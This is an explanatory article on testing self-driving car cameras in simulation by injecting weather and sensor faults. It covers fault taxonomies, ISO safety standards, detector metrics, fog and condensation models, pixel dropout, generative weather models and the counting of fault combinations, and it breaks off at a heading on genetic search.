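# Testing self-driving car cameras in simulation with injected weather and sensor faults

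## What is being tested, and what counts as a camera fault?

Self-driving cars find the lanes, vehicles and people around them with cameras, usually helped by radar and by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The camera supplies most of the information about what an object is, such as whether it is a pedestrian or a post, or whether a traffic light is red or green. But camera images are easy to disturb. Smoke lowers their contrast, moisture blurs them, and a damaged image sensor leaves holes in them. Reproducing these problems on public roads would be slow and dangerous, so engineers do much of the testing in driving simulators. They deliberately corrupt the images from a virtual car's camera, which is called fault injection, and record how the car's software responds.

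The main component under test is the object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. It learned to do this from a large set of example images. An image unlike those examples is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and a picture taken through a fogged lens may well be OOD. Good results in training don't guarantee good results on such images.

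### From the windshield to the brakes

Light reaches the camera through glass, either the windshield or a small protective window on the outside of the car. The glass alters the picture, and the international standards body ISO (2022) notes that the windshield's optical properties can matter to the safety of a camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026), a review of faults in outward-looking sensors, divides the camera itself into five subsystems: the lens, the camera body, the Bayer filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor (ISP).

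The lens focuses the light and the body holds the parts in position. The Bayer filter is a mosaic of red, green and blue filters on top of the image sensor, so each pixel measures only one colour. The sensor turns the light into numbers. The ISP then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. It also reduces noise, balances the colours and corrects lens distortion before the detector receives the image. The order matters for testing because a dead pixel on the sensor can corrupt the neighbouring pixels during demosaicing, while a fault in the ISP can ruin an image that the lens and sensor captured correctly.

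After the detector, tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next and estimates where each object is heading. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into commands for steering, motor and brakes. Time is short at every stage. Possenti and colleagues use Boreas, a public set of driving recordings whose camera takes ten frames per second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres between two of those frames. The tracker can often bridge one bad frame, but twenty in a row are much harder to bridge.

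### How to score a detector

A detector can make several kinds of error. A missed detection is a real object without a matching box, and a false detection is a box where no object exists. A misclassification is a box in the right place with the wrong class, such as "pedestrian" on a cyclist.

Testers usually judge whether a box is in the right place by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the detector's box and the true box share, divided by the total area that the two cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. Testers commonly accept a detection as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5, and each real object can match only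 one detection.

Two ratios follow. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Take a street scene with five objects (three cars, one pedestrian and one cyclist) for which a detector returns six boxes:

| Detection | Confidence | Class given | What is there | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Car | First car | 0.85 | Correct |
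| 2 | 0.90 | Car | Second car | 0.78 | Correct |
| 3 | 0.80 | Pedestrian | A shadow | 0 | False detection |
| 4 | 0.70 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | 0.60 | Correct |
| 5 | 0.55 | Pedestrian | Cyclist | 0.70 | Misclassification |
| 6 | 0.40 | Car | Third car | 0.35 | Too little overlap |

Three of the six detections are correct, so precision is 50%. The detector found three of the five objects, so recall is 60%. The cyclist and the third car count as missed even though each has a box on or near it.

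Average precision (AP) also takes the confidence scores into account. The tester goes down the list from the most confident detection to the least and recalculates precision and recall at each step. The first two detections take recall to 40% with precision still at 100%. The third, the shadow, adds nothing to recall, and the fourth takes recall to its final value of 60% at a precision of 75%. AP is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall, here 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55, or 55%. If the detector had given the shadow the highest confidence, 0.99, precision and recall for the whole list would have stayed the same, but AP would have dropped to 45%. This calculation uses the best precision available at each level of recall or beyond, as benchmarks often do. The example pools all classes for simplicity, whereas benchmarks normally calculate AP for each class and then take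 the mean. Some also average over several IoU thresholds.

None of these scores weights objects by location. A missed car at the far end of a car park counts as much as a missed cyclist ten metres ahead in the lane, so a fall in AP is only an indirect sign of danger.

### What a simulator supplies

A driving simulator such as CARLA, an open-source program used in much of this research, renders the images that a camera at a given spot on the virtual car would take. It also supplies exact ground truth, meaning the true position and class of every object. ISO points out that a complete and objective scene can exist only in simulation, because any human or machine observing a real road has a partial and possibly mistaken view. Exact ground truth helps most in bad conditions. A person labeling real photographs taken in thick smoke may be unable to find a pedestrian, but the simulator still has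 the pedestrian's exact coordinates.

Runs are also repeatable if the engineers fix the time step and the random numbers that control the traffic. They can then drive down the same street past the same pedestrian twice, once with a clean lens and once with a wet one, and attribute any difference in the results to the water. The drawback is that a detector may behave differently on rendered images than on photographs.

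An open-loop test scores the detector on a fixed set of images, so its mistakes do not affect later frames. If it misses a pedestrian in five frames, the sixth is unchanged. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on what it perceives. Missing the pedestrian in five frames may make it brake half a second late, so that in the sixth frame the pedestrian is closer and larger, and perhaps easier to detect, but the car has less road left in which to stop. Open-loop tests require few resources and also work on recordings of real traffic, but only a closed-loop test can show whether the car crashes or stops in time despite the mistake.

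### Faults, and systems that are not broken

The car industry takes its definitions of fault, error and failure from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. Its first part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related electrical and electronic systems. Possenti and colleagues restate the three definitions. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. According to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of the manual for a safety analysis program, a reduced ability to do the job also counts as a failure.

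If a connection inside the image sensor breaks, the broken connection is the fault. The error is the resulting column of pixels that reads zero where the road is grey, and the camera has failed once it no longer delivers the picture the car requires. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a shared vocabulary for automated driving, notes that an error in a subsystem can become a fault for the system around it. For the car, the damaged picture is then the fault, the missing bounding box around a pedestrian is the error, and the absent braking is the failure. The entry also separates permanent faults from transient ones and from intermittent ones, which come and go like those in a worn switch.

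Fog fits badly into this scheme because a camera that correctly records a grey view has no broken part. The detector's code may also run as written, and the car may still hit somebody. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked. A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where that assumption is false. It addresses the risk from functional insufficiencies, which include gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody thought to include, and performance insufficiencies, which are limits on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor. It does not cover faults that belong to ISO 26262.

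An insufficiency does no harm until something brings it out, and ISO calls that something a triggering condition. In the standard's own example, an automatic emergency brake on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weak classifier was there all along, and the circumstances around that particular sign triggered it. For a camera in smoke, the smoke is the triggering condition and the detector's poor performance at low contrast is the insufficiency. ISO lists the injection of potential triggering conditions among the ways to verify a system, which makes simulated smoke a recognised kind of safety test. (Both standards also exclude "smoke" from their scope, but there the word stands beside fire, heat and toxicity and evidently means smoke as a direct danger to people.)

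The two standards overlap, and ISO's overview of causes lists weather under both, as well as under several standards for electromagnetic interference. Rain on the lens, for example, only obscures the view, but rain that gets past a worn seal and short-circuits the electronics causes an ordinary malfunction.

### Five categories of camera fault

Perception researchers mostly ignore the distinction and use "fault" for both, and Possenti and colleagues do so openly. In this broad sense, a camera fault is any condition inside or outside the camera that corrupts its image, such as smoke or a dead pixel. Their taxonomy sorts faults in cameras, lidar and radar by root cause, and many of the camera entries come from an earlier failure analysis by Secci and Ceccarelli. The last column of the table gives the number of camera routines in the accompanying software.

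| Category | Root cause | Camera examples | Main standard | Routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Damage, ageing or electrical malfunction in the camera | Cracked lens, dead pixels, banding | ISO 26262 | 15 |
| Environmental | Conditions outside the camera | Rain, fog, smoke, dirt, glare, condensation | ISO 21448 | 13 |
| Calibration | Wrong or drifting settings and alignment | Loss of focus, colour cast, shifted mounting | ISO 26262 | 4 |
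| Software | Errors in the camera's firmware or ISP | Failed demosaicing, lost data, delayed frames | ISO 26262 | 6 |
| Synergistic | Several faults that interact | Cracked lens with condensation | Both | 3 |

Smoke is an environmental fault, listed with airborne dust and debris under "external scatter", and it reduces the image's contrast. Condensation is also environmental, since humidity leaves a film of moisture that blurs the picture. Pixel dropout, the loss of some pixel values, can be a hardware or software fault. It is a hardware fault if the image sensor has dead pixels, and a software fault if the sensor works but the software loses part of the data on the way, so that half the frame never arrives.

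Sorting faults by cause has a drawback when testing a detector, because the detector receives only pixels. A blurred image may come from condensation, an out-of-focus lens or a broken stabiliser. These belong to three different categories, but the detector has to handle the blur in each case. The cause still matters to the engineer because it determines how long the fault lasts and how to fix it. For example, condensation may clear in minutes, but a crack in the lens is permanent.

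The synergistic category has the weakest evidence, because Possenti and colleagues built its entries by combining single faults from the other categories rather than collecting them from cameras that had failed in this way. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, which identifies 30 sources of disturbance in car cameras, gives the idea of combining faults some experimental support. It modelled an obstructed view and windshield distortion, first separately and then together, and the loss of detection performance from the pair was not simply the sum of the two separate losses. Testers therefore can't predict the effect of combined faults by adding up the results from testing each fault alone.

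### A toolkit for injecting them

To make the taxonomy usable, Possenti and colleagues released an open-source toolkit with 94 fault routines, 41 of them for cameras. The routines work on recorded sensor data and need no simulator. The camera routines alter the finished image, after the ISP, to imitate a fault's visible symptom without simulating its physics. They are therefore easy to apply to other datasets, but a dead pixel added to a finished image skips the demosaicing that a real one would go through.

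Faults that vary in degree can be mild, moderate, severe or extreme. For a delayed image, these levels are lags of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames. At ten frames per second, the extreme lag is 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. Other faults are either present or absent. To simulate a crash of the camera's driver software, for example, the toolkit repeats the last good frame until the fault ends. A detector that looks at one frame at a time cannot detect the repetition.

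The toolkit injects faults in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. The user can write out a schedule, or set the number and length of the bursts and the share of frames to corrupt and let the toolkit choose the rest at random. Within a burst, a crack in the lens keeps its shape, while transient disturbances change with every frame. No frame receives more than one fault, so only the three synergistic routines can combine faults in a single run. The toolkit records the random seeds (the starting numbers for its random choices) and the category, severity and affected part for every frame, so another laboratory with the same clean recording can recreate each corrupted image exactly.

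The release does not include a test of a detector. Possenti and colleagues demonstrate the camera faults with example images and report no precision, recall or AP. The paper itself shows one frame from Boreas with one severe fault from each category. They have not calibrated the severity levels against cameras with real damage or against real bad weather, and they leave this to future work. "Severe" condensation and "severe" pixel loss are therefore program settings, and nothing yet shows that they are equally bad or equally likely on the road. Possenti and colleagues advise users to treat the toolkit's results as evidence of how sensitive a system is to a fault, not as safety figures.

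## How is a fault put into a simulated camera image?

A tester can corrupt the image at any stage between the virtual street and the detector. The choice decides which physical effects the test includes and how much modelling it takes. (Some testers skip the image and corrupt the detector's output instead, which is a different kind of experiment.)

### Where a fault can enter

| Injection point | What the tester changes | What this reproduces well | What it misses |
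|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scene | Adds smoke, fog or rain to the 3D world | Distance, hidden objects, lights and shadows | Faults inside the camera |
| Optics | Blocks, bends or scatters light on its way to the sensor | Droplets, poor focus, glare | Faults in the electronics |
| Sensor electronics | Alters the raw pixel values before the image signal processor (ISP) | Dead pixels, noise, and the ISP's response to both | Anything outside the camera |
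| Finished image | Alters the picture that the detector will receive | Lost data, late or repeated frames | Light that the image no longer contains |

It makes sense to add smoke to the 3D scene, because a cloud placed there hides the objects behind it and not those in front. But the game engines behind most driving simulators include only a few kinds of weather. The Udacity simulator, a simple program for testing lane keeping, offers rain, snow, fog and different times of day. Anyone who wants a dust storm has to program it into the engine.

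Faults in the optics are harder to inject because a game engine normally renders with an idealised pinhole camera, in which all light passes through a single point. This camera has no lens or window for a droplet to sit on, so the tester has to add the glass to the model or imitate its effect after rendering.

Sensor faults pose a similar problem because the engine outputs a finished colour picture. To inject a dead pixel properly, a tester has to convert the picture back to raw data by keeping one colour per pixel, as the Bayer filter would. The tester then inserts the defect and runs a model of the ISP. Possenti and colleagues skip these steps in their toolkit because raw formats differ between cameras.

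The easiest method is to alter the finished image. This is correct for faults that arise after the ISP, such as a frame whose lower half never arrives, but it is too late for optical faults. A wet lens, for example, can spread light across the image from a bright headlamp or from something just outside the frame. The finished image doesn't record how far the headlamp's brightness exceeded the maximum pixel value, or what was outside the frame.

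### One simulation step

Suppose a virtual camera takes ten frames per second and a tester wants to add smoke to its images. One step of a closed-loop test then runs as follows.

1. The simulator moves every car and pedestrian forward by 0.1 seconds and renders the clean image. It also outputs a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel, and the true boxes around the objects. Then it pauses.
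2. The injection program looks up the present state of the fault, such as the position and density of the smoke, and calculates the altered image.
3. The program stores both images along with the fault's settings.
4. The detector receives the altered image only. The tester can run a second copy on the clean image for comparison, without letting the car act on it.
5. The planner and controller respond to the detections, the simulator applies the steering and braking, and the next step begins.

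Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a loop of this kind in the Udacity simulator for *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. Their simulation waits until the altered image is ready, so a slow alteration does not make the car react late. Without alteration, each step took about 0.47 seconds of computing. The driving network used only 1.2 milliseconds of that, and communication, image handling and logging used the rest, so a simple filter adds little to the time a test takes. The pause also removes any real delay, so testers studying delays have to inject them.

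The car's commands still take effect in the unaltered simulated world, so water painted onto the image does not make the road slippery. Baresi and colleagues therefore left out rain and snow, since a car on a slippery road may need a different steering angle than on a dry one. Other sensors' readings also stay the same unless the tester alters them separately.

The true boxes don't change either, so if smoke hides a pedestrian completely, the detector gets a miss that no detector could have avoided. That miss should count in a test of whether the car is safe in smoke, but it only adds noise when comparing two detectors. For a comparison, the tester may prefer to leave out objects with almost no remaining contrast.

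### Fog and smoke

Fog does two things to a picture. It removes light that was travelling from an object to the camera, and it adds light from elsewhere, mostly daylight that the droplets scatter toward the camera. Follow one ray from the object and let L be its brightness after a distance x. Over each short stretch the ray loses a fixed fraction β of its light per metre and gains a fixed amount q:

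dL/dx = −βL + q

The loss and the gain balance when L equals q/β. Call this value A. The equation then becomes dL/dx = −β(L − A), which means that the difference between the ray's brightness and A shrinks exponentially. If the ray starts with brightness J and reaches the camera after a distance d with brightness I, then I − A = (J − A)·exp(−βd), or

I = J·exp(−βd) + A·(1 − exp(−βd))

Here J is the pixel's brightness without fog, and I is its brightness with fog. A is the airlight, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The distance d comes from the depth map. Engines often store depth along the camera's axis, but at the side of a 60° view the ray is 15% longer, and careful programmers correct for this. The extinction coefficient β, in units of 1/metre, covers both scattering and absorption. The factor exp(−βd) is the transmission, the share of the object's light that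 reaches the camera. A program applies the equation to the red, green and blue values of every pixel.

Testers usually specify fog by its visibility rather than by β. Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, in *WP2 State of the Art*, a review of simulation methods from the French PRISSMA project on validating automated vehicles. That definition gives V = −ln(0.05)/β, or roughly 3/β, so a visibility of 50 metres corresponds to a β of about 0.06 per metre.

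Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, the wall directly behind has a brightness of 125, and the airlight is 200. In clear air, the coat and wall differ by 75 levels. At 10 metres in this fog, the transmission is 55%, so the coat rises to 118 and the wall to 159, a difference of 41. At 30 metres, the transmission is 17%, so the coat rises to 175 and the wall to about 188, which leaves the detector a difference of only about 12 levels to separate them.

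The 5% threshold is a convention, and an older one uses 2%. Possenti and colleagues use the 2% threshold in their fog routine for lidar, where V = 3.912/β. A visibility of 50 metres then gives a β of 0.078, and only 10% of the contrast remains at 30 metres, compared with 17% under the 5% threshold. Two laboratories can therefore both report testing at 50 metres' visibility when their fogs were noticeably different.

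Smoke seldom fills a street evenly. When β changes along the ray, the product βd no longer describes the loss of light. The program has to divide the ray into short pieces, multiply the length of each piece by the local β, and add up the results. This sum, called the optical depth, replaces βd in the equation. For example, a cloud that begins 10 metres from the camera and is 5 metres thick, with a β of 0.3, has an optical depth of 1.5. It lets through 22% of the light from an object behind it, whether the object is just behind the cloud or 50 metres further on, and does not dim objects in front of it.

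The cheapest imitation is a flat overlay, which mixes the same share of grey into every pixel and needs no depth map. This table compares it with the other two cases, with the overlay matched to the fog at 10 metres:

| Distance to object | Contrast left in even fog, 50 m visibility | Contrast left under flat overlay | Contrast left with the 5 m cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 84% | 55% | 100% |
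| 10 m | 55% | 55% | 100% |
| 30 m | 17% | 55% | 22% |
| 60 m | 3% | 55% | 22% |

The overlay makes nearby objects too faint and distant ones far too clear, and no setting can correct both errors. A detector could therefore pass the test by finding a truck at 60 metres that would be practically invisible in the real fog.

Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, is the most popular way to make fog uneven, according to Gruyer and colleagues. The program can apply the noise in two dimensions or three. Two-dimensional noise gives each pixel its own fog density, but the density stays constant along that pixel's ray, so a post in front of a dense patch fades along with the car behind it. Three-dimensional noise avoids this by varying the density along each ray, but it requires many more calculations. If each ray is divided into 50 pieces, a 1280×720 frame needs 46 million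 density values.

Even with the right distances, the equation is an approximation. Gruyer and colleagues derive it from the full equation for light in fog by dropping the term for light scattered in from all other directions. They say this requires daylight with no other light source, a roughly horizontal view and a uniform atmosphere that does not absorb light. Smoke can badly violate the last condition because soot absorbs light. This raises β without adding to q, so A = q/β falls and the smoke looks dark. A tester can imitate this by choosing a darker A, but not in a program that fixes A at a pale grey.

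Gruyer and colleagues compared the simple equation with a Monte Carlo simulation, which follows many random light paths through the fog, for a city street with a visibility of 20 metres and the same airlight. The equation produced a brighter picture without any blur, in which two pedestrians on the right were partly visible. The Monte Carlo simulation hid them completely. This is one scene in very dense fog, but the error is dangerous because a test using the equation would be too easy. The equation is even less accurate at night, because every headlamp and street lamp lights the fog around it and produces a halo whose size depends on the droplets. Monte Carlo simulation can model these halos, but it is slow, so the equation remains the usual choice for large numbers of images.

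### Condensation and droplets

Water droplets on the camera's window are far out of focus because they are only a few centimetres from a lens focused on the street. For example, a camera might have a lens opening 3 mm wide, 50 mm behind the window, and produce a 1280×720-pixel image that spans 60° horizontally. Light from any distant point then passes through the window as a bundle 3 mm wide. A droplet 0.5 mm across intercepts about 3% of such a bundle and affects a patch of the image about 78 pixels wide, so it leaves a faint, broad smudge instead of a dark dot. Condensation consists of thousands of such droplets, whose smudges overlap and affect the whole image.

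Each droplet acts as a small lens, and its shape determines where the light it intercepts goes. In this camera, a deflection of 1° moves light by 19 pixels, about the width of a pedestrian 30 metres away. Flat droplets therefore smear the image locally. Strongly curved ones spread light across the entire frame, creating veiling light, a haze that brightens dark areas and lowers contrast. The sun or an oncoming headlamp makes this haze much stronger. A large raindrop can cover the whole 3 mm bundle, so the detector receives a blurred patch of displaced light, often with sky where the road should be. An uneven film of water can also shift the focus of the whole image.

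The veil is the same for near and far objects because all the light passes through the same wet glass. A flat overlay is therefore a fair model of this part of condensation, though a very poor one for smoke.

Most image tools imitate condensation with a blur filter, which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This is quick, but it differs from wet glass in at least three ways. One is that it removes fine detail that a real camera would retain. If droplets cover 60% of the window, the other 40% of the light still passes through the gaps and forms a sharp, weak image under the haze, whereas a blur filter smears all of the light.

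A blur filter applied to the finished image makes the glare from bright lamps too weak. Suppose a headlamp is 100 times brighter than the brightest value the image can store, and condensation droplets scatter 0.2% of its light onto each nearby pixel. On a linear scale from 0 to 255, the real glare adds 51 levels to those pixels. In the finished image, the lamp's brightness has already been cut off at 255, so a filter that spreads the same 0.2% adds only half a level. Testers can avoid this error if the engine lets them blur the image before bright values are cut off. A plain filter also blurs the whole frame equally, while real condensation has dense and clear areas.

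Optical ray tracing handles all of this. For each pixel, the program sends many rays out through different points of the lens opening. When a ray meets a droplet, the program calculates how the water bends it and follows it into the scene, including parts that the clean image does not show. At 100 rays per pixel, each frame needs 92 million rays, and the tester must also supply realistic droplet shapes. A compromise that needs less computation is to trace the droplets once, store how each one displaces and spreads the light, and reuse the result until the water changes.

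Falling rain can also be approximated. Gruyer and colleagues describe a method by Hasirlioglu that traces rays only to find which pixels a drop crosses while the shutter is open, then blends a pale rain colour into the background at those pixels. The resulting streaks have the right geometry, but the method doesn't simulate how drops bend light.

Condensation also changes over time. Droplets form, grow, merge with their neighbours and eventually run down the glass, leaving clear tracks. A heater or dry air then gradually clears the window. A simulation can keep a list of droplets and update their sizes before every frame or, more simply, raise and lower the covered share of the glass over time. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit can raise a fault from mild to extreme during a run, although their examples are of ageing parts in lidar and radar. Gradual change is the more realistic test for condensation,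 because a car that drives out of a cold garage into humid air loses its view over seconds or minutes, and the last frame before trouble starts may already be rather poor.

### Pixel dropout

A missing pixel is easy to simulate because the program just overwrites its value. The effect on the image depends on the pattern of missing pixels. If each pixel has an independent 1% chance of being lost, a 1280×720 frame loses about 9,200 of its 921,600 pixels. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall covers 1,000 pixels and loses about 10 of them, usually between 4 and 16, so the outline is still visible.

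Now suppose a transmission error deletes a band of 20 rows. This is 2.8% of the frame, but if the whole band crosses the pedestrian, it removes 400 of the 1,000 pixels, or 40%, and may separate the head from the legs. A band at a random height has about a 4% chance of removing the full 400 pixels and about a 90% chance of missing the pedestrian. The average loss is around 28 pixels, but almost no frame loses close to that number. A tester who reports only the share of lost pixels, or only the average result over many bands, will overlook the rare frames in which the band removes much of the pedestrian.

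Sensor damage causes defects that stay in the same place from one frame to the next. Possenti and colleagues list single pixels that stay dark or bright, parallel bands across the image, and pixels burned out by a strong light source such as a lidar laser. If each frame independently loses a random 1% of its pixels, the chance that a particular pixel is missing in ten successive frames is 1 in 10²⁰, whereas fixed defects covering 1% of the image remove the same pixels from all ten. A pedestrian crossing the street soon moves past any given defect, but a car ahead at a constant distance may have the same hole in it for minutes.

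The tester must also choose what value replaces a lost pixel. Black is the usual choice, but a stuck pixel can be white, and software that loses part of a frame may fill the gap with data from the previous frame. Old data is harder to notice because it shows a plausible piece of street.

Most isolated defects never reach the detector of a real car, because ISPs commonly include defect correction, which replaces a bad pixel with an estimate from nearby pixels of the same colour. The ISP finds bad pixels from a list made at the factory, or by looking for values that differ sharply from their surroundings. With 1% random loss, a missing pixel has a 92% chance that all eight of its nearest same-colour neighbours are intact, so the correction usually has good data to work with. Black dots in a finished image therefore test a defect that the ISP would normally have removed, and a detector that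 fails on them may be safe with the real sensor. Defect correction cannot repair the lost band, because the band's middle rows are ten rows from the nearest valid data, and no local average can restore a pedestrian's torso across that gap. A band lost after the ISP is not corrected at all, because the correction has already run.

Defect correction can also remove real details from an image. A distant tail light may cover only one or two pixels and be much brighter than the dark road around it, so an image signal processor (ISP) that searches for outliers could remove it as a defect. Only a test that injects faults into the raw data and then runs the ISP can reveal this problem.

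### Order and persistence

When a test combines faults, the program should apply them in the order in which they affect the light and then the data: smoke, wet glass, sensor, ISP and transmission. Suppose a test combines the blur from wet glass with a single dead pixel of value 0 in an even grey area of value 100. If the program blurs the image and then adds the dead pixel, the result is one black dot. If it adds the dead pixel first, a blur that averages squares of 5×5 pixels turns the dot into a patch of 25 pixels with a value of 96, which hardly anyone would notice. The second order is wrong because water on the window can't blur a defect in the sensor behind it.

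The order of the steps also matters for noise, though less obviously. The dark coat and the wall behind it differ by 75 levels. If the sensor's random noise is typically 5 levels, that difference is 15 times the noise. Fog at 30 metres cuts the difference to 12 levels but leaves the sensor's noise at 5, so the ratio falls to about 2.5. If the program adds the noise first and the fog second, the fog equation shrinks the noise along with the contrast, and the ratio stays at 15. The image looks foggy, but the detector's task is much easier than in real fog. Adding fog to recorded drives always causes this error to some degree, because the recording already contains the real camera's noise.

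A fault must also stay consistent from one frame to the next. If a program draws new droplet positions for every frame, the droplets flicker, which they don't do on a real wet window. The flicker may help the car, because an object hidden in one frame reappears in the next and the tracker can bridge the gap, or it may confuse a system that compares successive frames. In Possenti and colleagues' toolkit, some environmental faults combine a pattern that stays fixed for the whole burst with one that changes in every frame. A fixed pattern isn't enough for smoke, which should drift with the wind but otherwise stay in place on the street as the car drives toward it. This is simple to do when the smoke is part of the 3D scene, but awkward when it is added to the finished image.

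### Generating weather with diffusion and world models

All the methods described so far require someone to write down how a fault changes the light. Generative models instead learn what weather looks like from large collections of images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image emerges, guided by a text prompt such as "dust storm". It can also alter an existing image.

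Baresi and colleagues compared three ways of using an image-editing model to alter simulated driving images. Instruction-editing gives the model the whole image and a command, and the model may repaint any part of it. Inpainting protects the road with a mask from the simulator and repaints only the rest. Inpainting with refinement adds a second pass over the whole image, guided by the edges in the original, so that the old and new parts fit together better.

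The model may change the street along with the weather. If it widens the road, bends it to the left or adds a junction, the simulator's ground truth no longer matches the image. In a test of an object detector, a pedestrian could disappear into the repainted background, or a new one could appear there. The test would then count a miss or a false detection even though the detector had correctly reported what was in the image.

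To catch edits that changed the road, Baresi and colleagues used a second neural network to mark the road in the original and edited images. They rejected an edit if the similarity of the two road shapes was below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This check rejected about 48% of the images from instruction-editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement, and less than 1% from plain inpainting. They then had people judge 108 pairs of images and got a clear verdict on 87. The check had wrongly passed 3 of the 87, which is the 3% error rate in the paper's summary. But people found a changed road in only 23 of those pairs, so the check missed 13% (3 of 23) of the images it was meant to catch.

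The diffusion models were also slow, taking between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, and they could repaint the background quite differently from one frame to the next. Baresi and colleagues therefore used them only to produce training examples, with 2,000 image pairs for each method and each kind of scenery or weather. They then trained small networks on these pairs. Each network learned a single condition, so its results were steadier. It took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test run by less than 2%.

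In 108 simulated drives with four lane-keeping systems, the altered images led to 600 failures (collisions or departures from the lane), compared with about 30 from the simulator's own weather and lighting. But 411 of the 600 came from instruction-editing, the method whose images people rated least realistic, and Baresi and colleagues accept that unrealistic images may have misled the driving systems. The methods that produced more believable images found fewer than 100 failures each. Their results probably better reflect how the systems would handle real changes of scenery and weather.

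A smaller trial in CARLA used InterFuser, a driving system with three cameras and lidar. In this trial, the masks also protected pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. The altered images caused 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions with vehicles, none of which occurred with the original images. The masks protect labelled objects from alteration, but they also keep the road and the people on it clear, where real smoke would cover them. Baresi and colleagues generated images for 52 conditions, including smoke and fog, but the only similar condition in the driving tests was the dust storm. The old fog equation is still more suitable for obscured pedestrians, because it fades each object by a known amount and cannot move or delete it.

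World models generate the whole video. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker, describes a model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The model receives a first camera image, a text prompt that sets the weather and lighting, and a schematic drawing of the scene with lane lines and a box for every road user. It uses these and its own earlier frames to generate the next ones. A simulator moves the boxes in response to the car's driving, so the simulation runs in a closed loop. The single-camera version reaches 68 frames per second on one high-end processor.

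The boxes serve as ground truth, but the model may not generate a recognisable car in each one. NVIDIA checked this by running a separate vehicle detector on the generated frames of 1,000 test clips. The detector scored 0.40 out of 1 on a version of average precision that tolerates some error in distance. It scored only 0.22 on frames from an earlier training stage of the model, so the agreement between boxes and pictures can vary considerably. The comparison doesn't include the detector's score on the matching real videos, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the generated pictures rather than the detector.

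The model also produces its frames in groups. For one camera, a group has 8 frames, or 0.27 seconds of video, and the car's path is fixed for that time. At 50 km/h, the car travels 3.7 metres before a decision to brake can affect the camera image. With four cameras, the group has 16 frames and the distance doubles. Image quality also declines over a drive. NVIDIA measured how much the generated video differed from real video (lower is better), and the value rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five. If a car fails near the end of such a run, the tester has to find out whether the weather or the decline in image quality caused the failure.

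In February 2026, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, adopted its own world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Engineers can control the car's driving and the layout of the scene, and they can use text to set conditions such as the weather. The model also generates lidar data, so a stormy image is no longer paired with a lidar scan from clear weather. Waymo uses it to simulate situations its cars rarely encounter, including tornadoes and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

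A text prompt gives a tester poor control over test conditions, though. "Thick smoke" has no β that a tester can raise in even steps to find the density at which a detector begins to miss pedestrians. World models are also a doubtful source of camera faults. Before training OmniDreams, NVIDIA removed recordings with unreliable sensor data or visible image defects, such as colour fringes from the lens, so the model has had few chances to learn what a faulty camera produces. A tester who wants dead pixels in a generated rainstorm still has to add them to each frame afterwards.

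## How do testers find the combinations of faults that cause harm?

On a damp street near a fire, a car's camera may have smoke in front of it, moisture on its window and a few dead pixels on its sensor, all at once. Testing each fault alone doesn't cover this case, because the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. Testing every combination would take far too long, so testers need a way to choose which ones to test.

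*SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2022) connects a search algorithm to the CARLA simulator to select the perturbations most likely to lead to a hazard, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. According to its abstract, a detector's score on a set of corrupted images isn't enough because many out-of-distribution images do not make the perception system fail. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a perception error that doesn't lead to a hazard: the detector mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian, but the car still stops.

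### Counting the combinations

In slides from January 2023, Ferreira and colleagues count 175 perturbations in 15 categories. Each category has its own intensity levels, and the count includes "no effect" as a level. If a tester applies two different perturbations in a row, there are 175 × 174, or 30,450, ordered pairs. A third perturbation makes 175 × 174 × 173, or about 5.3 million, ordered triples. At one minute per simulated drive, testing every pair would take 21 days and testing every triple would take 10 years.

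Both numbers are upper limits, because some of the pairs contain a "no effect" level and others contain two levels of the same category. A tester who accepts only the physically correct order needs one version of each combination. That leaves 15,225 pairs and about 878,000 triples, but the triples still take 20 months. A real camera can also have more than three problems at once. If the tester chooses a level for all 15 categories, there can be up to 10¹⁶ settings, even without counting different orders.

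The total also depends on how testers group the perturbations. *Safe AI for autonomous vehicles*, the first author's project page, mentions 30 transformations with several levels each, rather than 15 categories. Either way, the total is for a single street scene, and varying the pedestrian's speed, the car's speed or the shape of the road multiplies it.

### A genetic search, step by step

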